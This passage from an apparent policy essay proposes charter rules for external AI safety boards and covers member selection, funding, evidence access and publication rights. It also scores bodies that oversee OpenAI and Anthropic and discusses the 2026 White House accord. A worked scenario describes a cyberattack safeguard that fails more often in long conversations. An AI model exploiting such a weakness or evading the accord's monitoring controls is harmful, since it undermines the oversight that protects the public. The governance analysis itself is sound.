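| **Editorial control.** The board decides what to publish. Within ten days the company may redact only customers' data, legally privileged material, and details that would help someone copy or misuse a model. The board may describe and dispute each redaction. | Repeated cases | Repeated cases |
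| **Public response.** The company answers advice in public within 14 days, gives reasons for anything it declines, and doesn't go ahead until it has answered. | One case | One case |

### Members and money

A company that picks friendly board members seldom needs to steer them in any other way. Tobacco companies picked friendly members for their scientific board, and new appointees probably helped to turn an FDA committee in favour of peptides. Schuett and colleagues think a special committee should often choose an AI ethics board's first members, as one did for Meta's Oversight Board, and that the board should then choose their successors. But if the company appoints that committee, it can still get the members it wants, so these cases suggest that outsiders should control the selection from the start.

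Outside nomination is slow, and the nominating organisations have their own leanings. They may also nominate someone the company can't work with. Allowing the company to reject one candidate a year would reduce that risk without letting it shape the whole board.

Schuett and colleagues recommend much the same removal rule as the table: dismissal should require a special majority and a special reason, and members should not be dismissed over substantive decisions. The mass dismissal of the US vaccine committee is the clearest case for this rule. Schuett and colleagues do not specify how long terms should last. Members of Meta's Oversight Board serve three years and can renew twice, which allows them to gain nine years of experience. Renewable terms do little harm if the board decides on renewals, but if the company has a say, a single term is safer, as the evidence from Pennsylvania's judges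 suggests. The drawback of a single protected term is that a lazy member can stay for four years. The contract should also bind any business that takes over the product, since a reorganisation was enough to end DeepMind's health panel.

The rule on financial ties has the strongest statistical support, though the statistics don't show that money caused the bias. However, when the FDA tightened its limits on such ties, its committees lost a measurable amount of expertise. The table therefore bars only ties that could pay more if the company gets the outcome it wants, and allows up to two former employees or consultants as voting members of a nine-person board. The cooling-off rule will deter some experts who need the work.

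Schuett and colleagues prefer indirect funding, such as a trust that the company funds several years in advance, and the history of industry-funded science supports this preference. The main drawback of paying in advance is that it ties up a lot of cash. Schuett and colleagues also doubt that government money is a realistic alternative, but the partly government-funded Health Effects Institute suggests they are too pessimistic.

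### Questions, evidence and answers

A board can meet on fixed dates, whenever a listed event occurs, or both. Schuett and colleagues describe these options without choosing between them. Axon's armed drones and the FDA's dwindling referrals are reasons to use a list, because in both cases the host decided for itself that it didn't need to consult its advisers. The US reactor committee is the only long-running example of a compulsory list. A list that is too long would overload the board with minor changes.

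Independent voting costs only a few minutes per meeting, so even the weak evidence from the FDA's simultaneous votes is enough to justify it.

Access to raw evidence has the strongest record of changing what host organizations do. A monitoring committee that could see deaths by treatment group ended the torcetrapib trial, and another corrected AstraZeneca's claim about its vaccine. In 2023 Schuett and colleagues counted limited access to information as a drawback of external boards, since an internal board can get it more easily through colleagues. They also warned that a company could bury important facts in long documents. METR's access to Anthropic since October 2026 suggests that a company can give outsiders roughly the same information its own risk teams have. That removes much of the reason to prefer an internal board, which management can disband.

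Part-time members can't read thousands of test transcripts, so the board needs its own staff. Interviews will also take up employees' working hours. Holding them in private would also let the board act as a contact point for whistleblowers. Schuett and colleagues find that role promising but think a board could easily make things worse, for example if employees don't trust it. At least one member should have experience of whistleblowing cases.

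The right to publish lets other people act on advice that the host rejects, as hospitals did with aducanumab. Publication will sometimes embarrass the company, and a member might publish a mistake. The ten-day limit on redactions stops lawyers from delaying a report until after a launch.

Meta allows itself 60 days to answer its Oversight Board, which is the entire time between releases at a company that releases a model every two months. A 14-day deadline is tight but feasible, because the company's engineers already know the model. Schuett and colleagues expect binding decisions to be more effective than advice, but the evidence is inconclusive because Meta's board mostly makes binding rulings on individual posts, and restoring a post is much easier than recalling a model that customers have built into their products. Requiring the company to answer the board before release gives the board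 some leverage and leaves the decision with the company.

### A release in thirty days

Suppose an AI company plans to release a model in 30 days. In tests, a safeguard meant to stop the model from helping with cyberattacks failed in 50 of 10,000 attempts, or 0.5%. But 40 of those failures came from the 1,000 attempts that used long conversations, a rate of 4%. The company's safety board objects on day ten.

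| Day | Weak charter | Strong charter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Members get a ten-page summary with the 0.5% figure | The company gives notice and opens its test records |
| 7 | Members ask for detailed results, and the lawyers refuse | The board's staff find the 4% figure and interview the testers |
| 10 | The board objects in a private memo that the company may have tested long conversations too little | The board objects to the 4% figure and publishes a version without details that would help attackers |
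| 17 | The chief executive announces the release date | Engineers show the board a possible fix |
| 24 | A manager thanks members for their input | The company's public answer is due |
| 30 | The company releases the model and says it consulted outside experts | The company may release the model if it has answered |

The same people could serve on a board with a strong charter or a weak one. Under the weak charter, they correctly suspect a problem but can't prove it. When they raise it, a manager can truthfully reply that the safeguard works 99.5% of the time. If members serve one-year terms, the company can also quietly replace those who pressed it hardest.

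Under the strong charter, the company might fix the safeguard in ten days and repeat the tests in four. It could then report the new result on day 24 and release the model on time.

The company could also refuse. Suppose it replies on day 24 that attackers can get the same help from a competitor's model, and releases its own on day 30. The charter hasn't prevented the release, but if criminals use the flaw three months later, customers and courts will know that the company had a specific warning and how it replied.

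The board might also be wrong. Engineers could show that an automatic grader had marked 35 harmless answers as failures, and that correcting this lowers the failure rate in long conversations to 0.5%. The board would then withdraw its objection. Under the weak charter, nobody would have found the error, because members would never have seen the answers.

The strong charter delays the release only if the company hasn't answered by day 30. An answer on day 37 would delay the release by a week.

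### How the existing bodies score

The next table applies the rules to bodies that advise or check OpenAI and Anthropic. "Undisclosed" means the answer depends on a document the company has kept private. "Unclear" means public accounts don't settle the point, though a rule may exist. The table leaves out independent voting, which an evaluator doesn't need.

| Rule | OpenAI's well-being council | OpenAI's safety committee | Anthropic's trust | METR at Anthropic | Apollo and Transluce at OpenAI |
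|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside nomination | Unclear | Partly: the nonprofit appoints | Partly: trustees choose successors | No | No |
| Fixed terms | Unclear | Partly: agreements with two states protect it | Partly: terms of the override undisclosed | Unclear | No: short projects |
| Prepaid funding | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | METR takes no fee | Unclear |
| Barred ties and cooling-off | Unclear | Unclear | Partly: no equity, but a trustee moved straight to a company job | No: an evaluator on an earlier study was discussing a job | Unclear |
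| Triggers and notice | No: OpenAI briefed it on adult mode after announcing it | Partly: covers releases, full scope undisclosed | Unclear | Continuing access instead | No: agreed projects |
| Raw evidence and staff | Unclear | Partly: can request information | Unclear | Mostly | Partly: selected records |
| Editorial control | No: private advice | No: confidential proceedings | Unclear | Yes, with narrow redactions | Partly: broader redactions |
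| Public response | No | Can halt a release instead | Can replace directors instead | Unclear | Unclear |

No single body has both good evidence and the power to act on it, but a company could share the evidence one body gathers with another that can act on it. OpenAI has begun to do this by promising to give its safety committee Transluce's unredacted report. Anthropic could promise to give its trustees METR's full reports, which would help make up for the shortage of AI safety specialists among the trustees.

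METR's high marks call for caution. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026), a hostile blog post, argues that it is not. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those people. SE Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would often have to withdraw from an audit. METR also has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke.

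The last complaint is the most serious, because good access is little use if the company can end it after an unfavorable report. The October terms, which came after the post, let METR publish without a veto, but nothing public guarantees how long METR will keep its access. The social ties are a fair worry, but METR did disagree in print with Anthropic about whether Anthropic's July models had crossed a warning threshold.

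A small random sample of incident records is more likely to miss rare problems than common ones. If 50 of 1,000 records contain the same failure, an evaluator who reads 60 at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. If only one record contains it, the chance is 6%, so the evaluator will probably need a tip from an employee to find it.

### The White House accord

Six companies have promised the US government some outside checking. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's term for AI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the two-page document describes four layers of protection:

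- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems
- an internal team that checks those controls
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether they work
- an independent committee of the company's directors that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. They agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The deadline for the board review is less firm, as each company "will aim to have" its committee meet by 31 January, in the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external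 auditor*.

Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline, so a committee could review compliance in January before its auditor has reported. Four weeks is also too short for outsiders to nominate and vet an auditor, so most companies will probably hire a firm they already know.

According to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, the accord doesn't define who may audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that helped design its controls, agree a narrow scope and publish a favourable report. Desai's firm sells AI audits and would gain from stricter standards, but the accord does leave this gap. A company could fill it by putting the rules on ties, evidence and publication into the auditor's contract.

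Duball reports that the government announced no means of enforcing the safety commitments it reached with major AI developers (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said "this is a start", and the signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

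#### Who will write the standards

An audit can be no stricter than the standard it applies. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Three of them, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, plan to launch a permanent body for this work by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. It will apparently be called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

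The companies know the technology better than anyone else, and a common standard would make it harder for one of them to gain by neglecting safety. But they would be writing a standard that they later have to meet, and like the cigarette makers they could share an interest in a weak one. The rules on nomination and funding would help too. If people whom the companies didn't choose held most of the votes, the companies could supply expertise without deciding how strict the standard is.

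#### The government's own testing centre

A government laboratory could in principle check the companies' auditors. The US has one in the Commerce Department, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). On 12 October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre six months earlier.

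The Associated Press said in November that officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). The centre also had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

An AI company that wants an independent board shouldn't let the government alone nominate or fund it. Elected leaders normally supervise government agencies, and closer supervision might improve coordination. But the administration opposes new federal AI legislation and wants the industry to succeed, so it has a reason to prefer reassuring findings. No report shows that the White House changed a test result, though outsiders can't check whether that preference has affected the centre's work unless the centre publishes it.

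### Objections

Many companies will refuse a charter this strong. Schuett and colleagues expect few to accept a powerful external board, because it would limit their control. Some companies have still accepted parts of such a charter. Meta funded its Oversight Board in advance, OpenAI made commitments to two state attorneys general when it needed their agreement to restructure, and Anthropic opened its offices to METR. A company that refuses also loses some credibility.

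Companies that want to keep final authority could use a compromise that Schuett and colleagues describe. The advisory board's decisions would bind the company unless its directors overrode them by at least the same percentage of votes. If five of nine advisers opposed a release, four of seven directors could overrule them. If eight of nine opposed it, all seven directors would have to vote to overrule them.

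Leaks are a second worry, though a board of nine adds few people to the hundreds or thousands of employees who already know a company's secrets. The most sensitive material, such as a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), can stay on the company's premises, because members seldom need a copy to judge whether a safeguard failed.

The shortage of experts without conflicting ties is harder to solve. A company can let specialists with conflicts of interest speak without voting, and it can pay members well. Members of Meta's board reportedly earn six-figure sums for part-time work. Schuett and colleagues also suggest that one external board could serve several companies. Three companies could share nine members instead of needing 27 for separate boards, though each member would have about three times as much work. A shared board would also learn from every company's mistakes. However,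 it would have to keep each company's secrets from the others, and the threat of losing all three contracts would be much greater than the threat of losing one.

Suppose waiting two weeks for a board's review costs a company $100 million, and a serious accident would cost it $2 billion. The delay pays for itself if it reduces the chance of an accident by more than five percentage points. Counting harm to other people would justify the delay for a smaller reduction, but the company doesn't bear all of that harm. A long delay could also send customers to a more careless competitor and leave the public less safe. These risks are a good reason to set short deadlines and start reviews during training. They are a weaker reason not to consult a board at all, since the company in the example could have met its original date by starting the review earlier.

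Even a good charter can't fully answer the objection that boards serve as cover for a lack of regulation. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Duball reports that Alex Pascal, who directs a Harvard centre on technology and society, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between companies would reduce the risks. An advisory board can't fine anyone, and it has no effect on companies that don't have one. Schuett and colleagues warn that a board can even reduce safety at its own company if other teams test less carefully because they expect the board to catch mistakes.

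A company can easily use a board that advises it privately as cover, by mentioning that the board exists and omitting what it said. If the board publishes its advice, a record of rejected warnings can give lawmakers a reason to act. The charter could also forbid the company to cite the board's support without publishing the full advice. These measures do not replace a law that applies to every developer.

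### If a company will accept only three rules

A company that accepts only three of the ten rules should choose outside nomination, access to raw evidence and staff, and the board's control over what it publishes. The right to publish lets a board tell the public about most other failures, such as the company refusing it information, consulting it too late or ignoring its advice. The right of access lets the board find problems worth reporting. Outside nomination is necessary because members friendly to the company would probably not use either right.

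Of the rules left out, fixed terms have the strongest case. Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and Elon Musk both got rid of advisers publicly, so publicity doesn't protect a board from a host that no longer cares what critics think of it. Most AI companies do care, because they have customers and regulators to reassure, and dismissing a board that can publish would damage their reputation. If a company has one dominant owner who agrees to a respected first board, fixed terms would be a better third rule than outside nomination.

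This selection leaves out the rules with the best statistical evidence, which cover financial ties and voting order. Researchers can measure the effects of both because FDA committees cast thousands of similar votes, but the effects they find are usually modest. A host organization that chooses every member, or hides the one test that failed, can change the advice completely, but such cases become public too rarely for anyone to calculate an odds ratio.
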